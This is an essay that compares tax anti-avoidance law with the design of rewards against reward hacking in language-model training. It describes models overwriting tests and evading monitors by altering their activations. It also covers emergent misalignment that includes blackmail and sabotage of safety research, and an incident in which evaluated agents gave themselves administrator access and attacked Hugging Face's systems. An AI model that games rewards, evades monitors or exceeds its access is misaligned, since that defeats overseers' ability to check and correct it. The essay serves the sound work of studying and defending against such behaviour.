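### Why cancelling a tax benefit is often too little

A general anti-avoidance rule that only cancels the tax benefit works much like disgorgement. Canada's rule worked this way from 1988 until the 2024 reform, and Britain's did for about its first three years.

Suppose a scheme saves $100 in tax, and the tax authority finds and defeats 30% of such schemes. The taxpayer keeps $70 on average. In the worst case they pay the $100 they owed anyway, plus interest and their adviser's fees. Cancelling the saving therefore does little by itself to deter a taxpayer who cares only about money. The table applies Becker's condition to cancellation and to the penalties in three countries.

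| Rule | Penalty, as a share of the tax saved | Chance of defeat at which the scheme stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | None | 100% |
| US economic substance rule, transaction disclosed | 20% | 83% |
| Canadian GAAR | 25% | 80% |
| US economic substance rule, transaction not disclosed | 40% | 71% |
| British GAAR | 60% | 63% |

The last column is 1/(1 + x), where x is the penalty as a share of the tax saved, and it leaves out interest and fees. At a 30% chance of defeat, the penalty would have to be about 233% of the tax saved to cancel the expected gain. Taxpayers also worry about publicity and years of litigation, so the penalties probably deter more schemes than the formula suggests. The American penalty is also unusually strict, because a taxpayer can't escape it by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

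### The same choice in a group of eight attempts

Suppose GRPO samples eight attempts at a coding task. Two solve it honestly, two use an exploit and four fail. An honest solution or an undetected exploit earns a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. The table shows the advantages under four treatments of the exploits.

| Treatment of the two exploits | Group average | Honest success | Exploit | Ordinary failure |
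|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reward set to 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Screened out | 0.33 | +0.67 | No signal | −0.33 |
| Reward set to −1 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

When training compares rewards within a group, taking back an exploit's gain already punishes it. A taxpayer who loses a benefit ends up level with people who paid their tax in the first place. Setting an exploit's reward to 0 instead puts it level with the failed attempts, and its advantage becomes negative because two honest attempts succeeded and raised the group's average above 0.

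The designer still has to catch exploits often enough. In this example, if the designer catches each exploit with the same probability, setting the reward for a caught exploit to zero makes exploits unprofitable on average once that probability exceeds two-thirds. Setting the reward to −1 lowers the threshold to one-third.

Screening never directly discourages exploits, however good the monitor is. If the monitor catches one of the two exploits, the other is compared with the six honest attempts and gets an advantage of +0.57, slightly more than if both had escaped. Screening can help indirectly, because an exploit's advantage shrinks as honest attempts succeed more often.

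### Groups without an honest success

Zeroing an exploit's reward punishes it only if another attempt in the group succeeds. If the six honest attempts all fail and the designer zeroes both exploits, every reward and every advantage is 0. This happens about 9% of the time if each honest attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, and about 74% of the time if each has a 5% chance. Taking back the gain is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where exploiting offers the largest gain.

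This may help explain why easier tasks reduced reward hacking in the programming experiments by Wong and colleagues. Without a monitor, every run ended in reward hacking on hard problems, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs ended in reward hacking, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

A negative reward still discourages exploits when no honest attempt succeeds. With two exploits at −1 and six failures at 0, the average reward is −0.25. Subtracting it gives each exploit −0.75 and each failure +0.25, so training reinforces the failures simply because they aren't exploits.

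Heavier penalties make this worse even when some attempts succeed. If the two exploits in the original group receive −9 instead of −1, the average reward falls to −2. An ordinary failure then has an advantage of +2 and an honest success has +3, so training reinforces failure two-thirds as strongly as success. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the heavier penalty moves an exploit's advantage only from −1.41 to −1.72, but it reduces an honest success's advantage from +1.41 to +0.74.

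### Exploits that gain nothing

If training rewards followed the net-profit limit in *Liu*, training would reinforce exploits that add nothing to the reward. The function in the section on substance over form sorts every list correctly but also stores the answers to the visible tests. It would have earned the reward without the stored answers, so its net gain from them is zero and there is nothing to disgorge. It keeps its reward of 1, and training reinforces storing answers along with writing the sorting code.

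Wong and colleagues found something similar when they screened attempts using perfect labels. The exploit in their experiment was overwriting the tests, and they counted an attempt as reward hacking only if it did this without also solving the problem. Screening removed every such attempt from training, but reward hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

The screening had left in attempts that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, and attempts that overwrote the tests in a way that didn't work. In a run that the researchers examined, these made up most of what remained. Training reinforced the attempts that solved the problem, and overwriting spread with them until the policy often stopped doing so. A penalty would at least have discouraged overwriting whenever the policy used it in place of a solution. In earlier experiments on the same loophole, with only three runs per setting,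 penalties based on perfect labels kept reward hacking at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9%.

A designer can avoid this by treating the overwriting itself as the violation, whether or not it gained anything. Wong and colleagues partly did this by pairing screening with monitors that flag attempts more readily, which drops most attempted exploits too. However, such monitors also drop more honest work.

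### Penalties, evasion and collapse

When a monitor is imperfect, a penalty also gives the policy information about what triggers the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using such a monitor. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, a threshold penalty is the same for every flagged attempt, and screening drops flagged attempts.

When the monitor was a probe that read the model's activations, policies evaded threshold penalties in two stages. They first shifted towards exploits that the probe already missed. Once reward hacking was common, their activations changed so that the probe rated the same text as less suspicious. This change was concentrated in and near the layer that the probe read.

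Screening completely prevented the second stage but not the first, so reward hacking could still spread. It had no benefit with model judges. Of the other two settings, medical advice had the better result. There, a probe combined with screening, a lower threshold and easier questions reduced agreement with patients' wrong suggestions by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, a similar combination reduced invented facts by only 9 points, and screening seemed to make the result slightly worse.

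The strongest penalties sometimes made the policy much worse at the task. In 12 of 670 runs, all on programming tasks, correctness fell below half its starting rate without any recognised exploit taking over. Some policies returned the input unchanged, printed a greeting or filled the answer with blank lines. This drop in correctness occurred in 40% of runs that combined a progressive penalty with the highest weight, which was twice the reward for a correct program.

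A group of eight shows how this can start. Suppose seven honest failures each receive a mistaken penalty of −1, and one empty answer escapes with 0. The average is −0.875, so the empty answer has an advantage of +0.875, although it is no better than the others. In the collapsed run that Wong and colleagues illustrate, nearly all the flagged attempts were in fact false alarms. (Two of the 12 collapses had another cause, a reward that gave partial credit.)

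*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports more encouraging results for penalties. It used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with the programming and medical loopholes. Its best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in reward hacking. It warns that imperfect monitors and variation between runs make such results hard to rely on.

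### Heavier sanctions in SocioHack

Liu and colleagues varied penalties differently in SocioHack, their set of simulated rule systems, where the scoring criteria already included sanctions. For example, a plan for gaining attention on social media lost 10 points if the platform removed the content and 100 if it suspended the account. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged.

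Larger sanctions delayed the policy's first loophole but hardly changed how many it eventually found. Even when sanctions were 20 times the normal level, the policy rediscovered most of the loopholes that real institutions had closed. This is probably because the sanctions applied to particular bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and not to defeating the rule's purpose. A plan that stayed within the rules could avoid the sanctions, however large they were. One plan for the airline-ticket system included precautions against the airline's sanctions.

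A GAAR-style penalty would punish the avoidance itself. The simulation can't show how well that would work, because no penalty in it depended on a judgment of purpose.

### Reward hacking that spreads

An exploit may do more harm than worsening the policy for the task at hand. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks with loopholes and found that models which learned to reward hack also behaved badly elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that these models pretended to accept their training goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful aims. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists cooperation with malicious users. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

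Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, along with hints about how to exploit them, and trained it with GRPO. They then measured misbehaviour in three ways:

- An automated auditor held long conversations with the model, looking for misaligned behaviour.
- In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to prevent the introduction of a system that would detect misalignment.
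- In another, it could invent a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to reward hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. The hints make this setting less natural than an ordinary training run, because the model didn't have to discover the exploits itself.

If this result holds generally, a missed exploit does damage beyond the task where it occurs. That would strengthen the case both for detecting exploits and for having a remedy that works when detection fails.

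### Permitting the exploit

Inoculation prompting is such a remedy. The designer leaves the exploit's reward unchanged and adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits the exploit. Jose and Stastny's version included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The designer removes the instruction after training.

The closest legal parallel to inoculation is a tax break that Congress wants people to use, such as a tax-favoured savings account. Nobody would assume that someone who uses one also cheats in other ways. One explanation of why inoculation works is similar. A model that exploits tests against the designer's wishes may learn to be the kind of assistant that ignores people's wishes, but exploiting them with permission gives it no reason to learn this.

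In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained with the instruction still learned to reward hack, but their misbehaviour scores were close to those of models that never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation the most reliable of the remedies they tried. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models. However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

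The permission apparently has to be in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny tried giving it in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model endorsed this view when questioned and defended it in debates. But after it learned to reward hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misbehaviour, and the four runs with them scored 0.37 to 0.55. The documents also made the model learn the exploits faster.

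Inoculation is less dependable for stopping the exploit itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt while the prompt hinted at it, but almost never after the researchers removed the hint. In the earlier three-run experiments on overwriting tests, some inoculated models kept the exploit almost completely and others hardly used it.

The bad behaviour may also remain but appear only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on fixed examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, with an inoculating instruction. The models did well on standard tests, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the instruction in form, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

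A monitor that misses some exploits leaves them mixed in with honest attempts. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of diluting bad examples in this way by training GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format resembling the code examples. A designer who screens imperfectly and then runs only standard tests could therefore miss the resulting misalignment.

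### Recontextualization

A related method discourages the exploit while the policy works and permits it only when the training program updates the weights. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, describe three steps:

1. The policy attempts the task with an instruction not to misbehave, such as "be honest to the user".
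2. The grader scores the attempt as usual, flaws included.
3. The training program replaces the instruction with a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", and updates the weights as if the policy had been responding to that.

If the attempt was honest, the policy learns to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie. If the attempt was dishonest and the grader rewarded it, the policy learns to lie only when told to. The order is essential, since the policy became a reward hacker even with perfect labels when the researchers encouraged misbehaviour during the attempt and removed the encouragement for the update.

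Azarbal and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task: answers graded on easily gamed criteria, programs with one wrong test, emails checked by a lie detector, and conversations where flattery earned reward. It reduced gaming in all four compared with ordinary training. On the first kind, a general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than one describing the particular exploit. Designers may therefore not need to know in advance which exploits the grader will miss.

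The lie-detector experiment also shows how penalties can fail. In the ratings used to train the reward model, an undetected lie scored 2, an honest email 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector caught 70% of lies, so if detection were random, a lie would score −0.1 on average, far less than an honest email. But detection wasn't random, so the best strategy was to tell the lies that the detector missed. Recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training with the same flawed reward, although part of the benefit came from a side effect of how GRPO limits the size of its updates.

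With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did better than recontextualization, leaving deception in 4.4% of emails rather than 6.0%. So a designer with a good detector is probably better off penalizing what it finds. Recontextualization also made models slightly worse at following precise instructions. In the flattery experiment, models scored about 55.5 on a test of this, compared with 57.6 after ordinary training. Repeatedly training a model on honest answers to a prompt that told it to lie could plausibly have this effect.

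## Revising rewards after an exploit is discovered

The remedies described so far act before the training program updates the weights, but designers often find an exploit weeks later. Tax authorities also face this problem, because they receive returns long before anyone examines them, and the law has several ways of changing the result afterwards.

### How tax law reaches back

A tax authority can reopen an old assessment within a time limit. In Britain, the limit is normally four years from the end of the tax year, but it is six if the taxpayer was careless and 20 if the taxpayer deliberately underpaid.

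Court rulings also apply to past conduct, because judges decide what the law already meant. Between 2001 and 2010, Rangers, a Scottish football club, put about £47 million into trusts that lent money to its players and staff. Nobody expected the borrowers to repay, and the club treated the loans as untaxed. Two tribunals mostly agreed with the club, but an appeal court reversed them in 2015. In 2017, five years after the company that ran the club went into liquidation, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the money had been taxable pay all along.

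Legislatures sometimes openly change the law retroactively. In 1986, the US Congress created an estate tax deduction for selling shares to an employee ownership plan, but forgot to require that the deceased had owned the shares. One executor bought shares and resold them to a plan at a loss of about $630,000 to save $2.5 million in tax. Congress corrected the mistake a year later, retroactive to 1986, and the Supreme Court upheld the correction in *United States v. Carlton* (1994).

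Britain went much further back with the loan charge, a 2017 law against schemes like the one Rangers used. It covered loans made since 1999 that were still outstanding in April 2019, and taxed them as if the borrower had earned it all in a single year. About 50,000 people faced the charge, many of them contractors whose advisers had told them the schemes were legal. Some loans dated from years that the tax authority could no longer reopen. The government denied that the charge was retrospective, because it applied to loans outstanding on a future date, but many borrowers thought it was retrospective all the same.

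An independent review in 2019 found that the law had been too unclear before December 2010, and the government dropped the charge on loans made before then. It also refunded some people who had already settled. The tax authority has acknowledged ten suicides among people facing the charge. In 2025, nine years after announcing the policy, the government offered cheaper settlements to many of those who still owed money, following a second review.

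### Why a reward can't be reclaimed

A tax authority can reverse a benefit by sending a bill, but developers can't reverse a training reward this way. The training program used the reward once, to calculate an update, and all that remains is a small change spread across billions of weights.

Even a saved copy of the update would not be enough to undo it. After T updates, the weights are

θ_T = θ₀ + u₁(θ₀) + u₂(θ₁) + … + u_T(θ_T₋₁),

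where θ₀ is the starting weights and each update u depends on the weights just before it. Suppose the tenth update rewarded an exploit. Subtracting u₁₀ leaves u₁₁ and everything after it, which the program calculated from attempts by a policy that had already learned from u₁₀. If that policy used the exploit more often, the later updates reinforced it further.

The effects of an exploit can also spread to other models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how some OpenAI models learned in training to keep mentioning creatures. OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and the new models picked up the same habit. Correcting the original reward at that point would not have changed any of these models.

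### Correcting the grader and rescoring old attempts

The response that uses the fewest resources is to correct the grader and continue training. The exploit stops earning a reward, but the policy still uses it, and training can discourage it only in groups where some other attempt succeeds. In the coding task where honest attempts pass 40% of the time, the chance of getting such a group depends heavily on how often the policy already uses the exploit.

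| Share of attempts using the exploit when the designer corrects the grader | Groups of eight in which nothing succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 99% | 97% |

By the last row, penalizing the exploit hardly helps, because 92% of groups would contain eight exploits and no other response to compare them with. Correcting the reward may therefore be enough if the designer does it early, but the policy can remain stuck on the exploit if the correction comes late.

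A designer can also run the corrected grader over stored trajectories. This takes more computing time and requires the right records. For example, the copied software library described earlier would pass any new tests, so the designer would need the agent's log to reject it. Rescoring can show when an exploit first appeared, which tasks encouraged it and how much reward it earned. The weights don't change until the designer trains on the new scores.

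Training on old attempts is awkward because an earlier version of the policy produced them. The standard correction weights each attempt by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and one old attempt can outweigh all the others. Training programs usually cap these weights, which keeps the updates stable but makes them less accurate.

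### Training against the exploit

The next option is to train the model further against the exploit, using penalties or examples of better behaviour. This can remove the visible exploit but often leaves related ones. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, and found that it sometimes went on to tamper with its own reward. Retraining it not to game the milder tasks made the tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

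Anthropic researchers found that reward hacking led to wider misbehaviour in a model. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A designer who checked only the kind of conversation used in the corrective training would have thought the problem was solved.

Unlearning methods try to remove something specific from a model, such as a set of facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the facts were gone. They retrained models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from those. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. The figure may not carry over to exploits, which are habits rather than facts, but it's a good reason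 not to treat an exploit's absence in tests as proof that it has been removed.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Training programs regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit removes everything the policy has learned since, including whatever was useful. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, and at step 400 the designer discovers an exploit that first earned a reward at step 120. The designer goes back to step 100 and repeats 300 steps.

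Choosing which checkpoint to restore can be hard. An exploit may appear in one attempt per thousand long before a monitor detects it, and rescoring old attempts will miss early cases if the new grader has low recall. The designer also has to fix the grader before resuming training, because a model trained from the old checkpoint can learn the same exploit again.

Some evidence for starting clean comes from *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case where the teacher gave higher rewards to the student's worse answers, and training collapsed. The student recovered when the researchers excluded the bad answers from the updates, and training never collapsed when they started with a student whose answers were cleaner. This is only loosely comparable to a rollback,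 since the cleaner student wasn't an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

### Training a fresh model on filtered trajectories

The most expensive option is to abandon the weights and train a new model on the old policy's trajectories, after filtering out the exploits. This keeps much of what the old policy learned, along with every exploit the filter misses. In *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2% of the traces from OpenAI's o4-mini in the final, filtered training set still contained reward hacking. At that rate, a set of 100,000 trajectories would contain about 1,200 examples of the exploit.

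Even a perfect filter might not be enough. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers filtered the trajectories of teacher agents with unsafe habits and trained students on what was left. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teachers' outputs, yet the students still picked up the habits. The remaining actions were, if anything, more cautious than an ordinary model's, so a student that simply copied them should have become safer.

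The filtered trajectories did differ in style, with the teachers' plans averaging about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the ordinary model. A simple classifier based on word counts separated the two perfectly. But the trait may not be in particular words. Training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the paper suggests that models with similar weights may share behaviour that the text never expresses. If so, a designer would do better to collect trajectories from a checkpoint that never learned the exploit, even if trajectories from later checkpoints look clean.

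### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do with a trained model after agents it was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. At least some were impossible by accident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that ExploitGym's developers hadn't meant to include flaws that can't be used in an attack, but that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the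 board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they had read about the evaluation online and believed the grader would also check their records to see whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so it would have accepted the flags. OpenAI describes the search for solutions as a primary cause of the attack, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. In either case, the attack added nothing to their scores. Checking how an agent reached its answer is usually a good idea, but on an impossible task, believing there was such a check gave the agents a reason to try to fool it.

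An evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so OpenAI looked for the origin of this behaviour in training. It searched the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of past trajectories, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the model mainly responsible for the attack, and the graders had rewarded some of it. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and received a positive reward.

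OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. The caution seems right, since a rising rate of cheating during training doesn't establish which rewards caused it. But the finding changes what the designer has to correct, because repairing the 198 tasks would improve the evaluation without changing the model.

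On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. It moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Among other changes, it is expanding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and give credit for stopping safely when the task is broken.

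### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already made companies delete models because of how they were built. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC ordered it to delete the photos and any models or algorithms developed even partly from the face data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order and paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

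The FTC's orders are a form of disgorgement for gains that can't be separated. Both the FTC and OpenAI treated the whole model as affected, so the FTC didn't have to work out how much each photo had improved Everalbum's software, and OpenAI didn't have to trace each reward through its derivative models. The FTC required the models to be destroyed, while OpenAI kept the weights under restricted access, which allows later study of what went wrong.

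The FTC orders a model deleted because a company obtained data wrongly, and would do so even if the model worked perfectly, whereas a designer withdraws a model because of what it might do. Deletion also deters companies, which can read about Everalbum and become more careful with their data. Deletion can't deter a policy in training, but the prospect of losing months of work might persuade the developer to check rewards sooner.

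### Testing an update before learning it

All these corrections would be less necessary if the training program could predict a reward's effect before using it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, developed a way to do this for agents that learn from a store of past experience. Each entry in the store, called a transition, records a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. When a new reward differs noticeably from what the agent's own reward model predicted, the program does the following:

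1. It copies the agent and trains the copy for a fixed number of steps on the existing store.
2. It trains another copy for the same number of steps, with the new transition included.
3. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of long-term reward, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. It adds the transition to the store only if including it did not lower the score.

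In one test, the agent was supposed to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gave it a false reward of +5. Collecting that reward repeatedly moved the box down. The agent had first trained in a version without the false reward, so it already estimated a higher value for moving the box up. A copy of the agent that learned from the +5 scored worse by that estimate, so the program discarded the transition.

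The method prevented reward hacking in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks where ordinary agents learned to hack, and it performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also proved a limited guarantee. If the estimate of each policy's true performance is never wrong by more than ε, the program will reject any transition that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

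The check had to look several steps ahead. Comparing the agent just before and after a single update was unreliable, because the policy changed only once the agent had begun to value the exploit, and by then its estimate rated the change favorably. A designer who corrects a policy late faces the same difficulty, except that here the estimate used to judge the change has shifted too.

Discarding suspicious transitions worked better than keeping them with a large negative reward, although penalties had often worked better in earlier experiments with language models. Penalties did worse here for a reason specific to this method. The penalised transitions in the store discouraged both copies from using the exploit, so comparing the copies no longer showed what a new one would do.

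The method needs some initial experience free of exploits. Without any, it did no better than ordinary training, though 300 steps were enough in the box task. It also can't reject an exploit that already scores well under the agent's estimate. In the boat race described at the beginning, an agent trained to value points would not reject circling to collect more of them. A simpler approach, training the agent on a frozen reward model with no check, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

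Checking only surprising rewards still made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The slowdown for a language model could be similar or worse. Suppose a run has 400 updates, and the program checks 20 of them, each time training two copies of the model for 20 updates each. The checks add 800 updates, which triples the length of the run, and scoring the copies takes additional time.

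### Early verdicts and late ones

An early verdict may be wrong, but training may have changed the policy by the time a later one arrives. If the early errors are random, waiting is usually a mistake. Random errors mostly just slow training, whereas the exploit may appear in nearly every attempt by the time a perfect verdict arrives 100 steps later. If the early judge consistently misses certain exploits, only a slower check of a different kind is likely to catch them.

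OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. On June 27, staff traced unusual network activity to the ExploitGym agents, but those on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, even after the attack the company at first regarded it mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of misaligned strategies for hard tasks. The retrospective review was far better informed, but by then the rewards had already shaped the models' behavior.

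For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This leads to more mistaken pauses, which is acceptable because a pause is easy to reverse. A reward is hard to reverse once it has been used in training, so a designer could similarly hold back doubtful attempts for a slower judge while the rest of the batch goes ahead. If the judgment comes within a few training steps, the policy will have changed little and the attempt will still be usable. If it takes a month, the designer should probably use the judgment to correct the grader and leave the old attempt out of training.

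Slow audits are still worth running if the designer can act on the results, which requires keeping checkpoints and full logs for longer than the slowest audit takes. Tax law limits how far back it reaches partly so that people can treat old years as settled. A policy in training doesn't need that assurance, so how far back the designer can go depends only on how much they can store.

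## Duties to disclose schemes and to report broken tasks

Disclosure rules require the people who sell or use a tax scheme to report it, preferably while it is new, so the tax authority doesn't have to find it alone through audits and retrospective reviews. In training, the agent attempting a task is often the first to detect that a test is wrong or that the task is impossible. A designer can give the agent a way to report the problem instead of working around it.

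### Who has to report, and what

Britain introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules in 2004. The duty falls mainly on promoters, the firms that sell avoidance schemes. *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, explains that a promoter has five days from first marketing a scheme to tell HMRC how it works. HMRC then issues a reference number, which the promoter passes to every client and clients enter on their tax returns. Since 2011, promoters have also had to name their clients. According to HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics explanatory guidance*, the duty passes to users if the promoter is outside the UK or can't disclose because of legal privilege, or if the users devised the scheme themselves.

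The duty covers only schemes with a hallmark, meaning a feature typical of avoidance, such as a promoter being able to charge a premium fee for the idea. Some avoidance has no hallmark, and HMRC's *Finding avoidance*, a manual for tax staff, accepts that people can correctly leave it undisclosed. A promoter who should disclose a scheme but doesn't risks a fine of up to £600 a day, or up to £1 million if a tribunal considers the daily fine too low.

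The United States puts the duty on taxpayers as well as their advisers. Taxpayers must file a form with their return for any "reportable transaction". These include transactions that the IRS has publicly listed as avoidance, deals sold under a confidentiality condition, deals whose fee the adviser refunds if the tax benefit fails, and losses above a certain size. The penalty for failing to report a listed transaction is 75% of the tax saved, up to $200,000 for a company. The IRS's time limit for assessing the tax also doesn't run out while the transaction remains unreported. Disclosure halves the penalty under the economic substance rule.

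The European Union's version, DAC6, has covered cross-border arrangements since 2020. Advisers normally have 30 days to report, and national tax authorities share the reports through a central directory. Some of the hallmarks that can make an arrangement reportable are very general, such as confidentiality conditions, fees that depend on the result and standardised documents (Arthur Cox, *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation*, 2026). The European Court of Auditors (2024) visited five countries, where the maximum penalty ranged from €20,000 a year in Cyprus to €900,000 in the Netherlands, and found that none of them had yet imposed one.

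### Too few reports in Britain, too many in Europe

HMRC uses disclosures to investigate the people using a scheme and to change the law. By April 2019 it had issued 2,468 reference numbers, but the annual total had fallen from 607 in 2005–06 to 16. Some promoters had stopped selling schemes and others had stopped reporting them. Promoters had notified HMRC of only about 113 of the roughly 250 loan schemes covered by the loan charge. They notified none after 2013–14, although about as many people as before kept using loan schemes.

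HMRC attributes this partly to a power it gained in 2014 to demand disputed tax up front. One of the three conditions for such a demand was that the scheme be notifiable under DOTAS, so disclosure now exposed clients to an immediate bill, which gave promoters another reason not to disclose schemes. The power can't explain everything, because disclosures had already fallen from 129 to 38 in the two years before it.

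A 2023 *Taxation* article reported that nobody had notified HMRC of a scheme since January 2021, and that the remaining promoters disclosed only when a tribunal ordered them to. HMRC can now give a reference number to a scheme it only suspects. Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21* reports that HMRC had done so for 19 schemes by September 2022, and had won 14 tribunal cases over failures to notify.

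DAC6 had produced more than 53,000 reports by the end of 2023, almost half of them from Germany. The European Court of Auditors sampled 50 and found that tax authorities had used only 16% of them. Four of the five countries in the audit had no systematic way to identify risky reports. The Netherlands had recently started scoring each report on features such as the arrangement's value and hallmarks, so that staff could review those with the highest scores.

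Poor drafting is part of the trouble. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) found both overreporting and underreporting, which it linked to broad hallmarks that countries interpret differently. Much of the information arrives as free text, and the form has no compulsory field for the non-EU countries involved. Arthur Cox describes advisers defensively reporting standard commercial deals. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) puts the cost to business at up to €340 million a year. At the average rate of reporting up to 2023, that is as much as €22,000 per report, though some of the money presumably goes on deciding what not to report. The Commission wants to delete the general hallmarks, exempt most companies already subject to the EU's 15% minimum tax, and give advisers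 90 days to report instead of 30. The changes would apply from 2028.

### A channel for reporting broken tasks

Suppose one of the five visible tests in the sorting task is wrong: it gives the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 3, 2. A function that sorts correctly will fail that test, so the only way to pass all five is to cheat. With a reporting channel, the agent can call a tool and fill in a short form giving the test's number, its expected answer, the right answer and a proposed correction. A script can confirm the report almost instantly. A free-text complaint that the task "seems ambiguous" would leave someone else to find the fault, as many DAC6 reports do.

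HMRC issues one reference number per scheme, however many people use it. A designer can likewise apply one report to every attempt at the same task. If the report arrives before the training program updates the weights, the designer can also avoid having to reclaim a reward later.

However, the channel needs its own reward. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains five correct functions that fail the faulty test, two exploits that pass by returning stored answers, and one report. The table shows the advantages under three treatments.

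| Treatment | Correct function | Exploit | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report earns nothing | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| The report earns 1 and the exploits earn 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| The report earns 1 and the designer rescores the rest with a corrected test | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

If reports receive no reward, training discourages them, much as the risk of an immediate tax bill discouraged disclosure in Britain. The last treatment is the best because it also rewards the honest functions. The exploits fail without a special penalty because the answer they stored for the faulty test is now wrong.

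### Gomez's experiment

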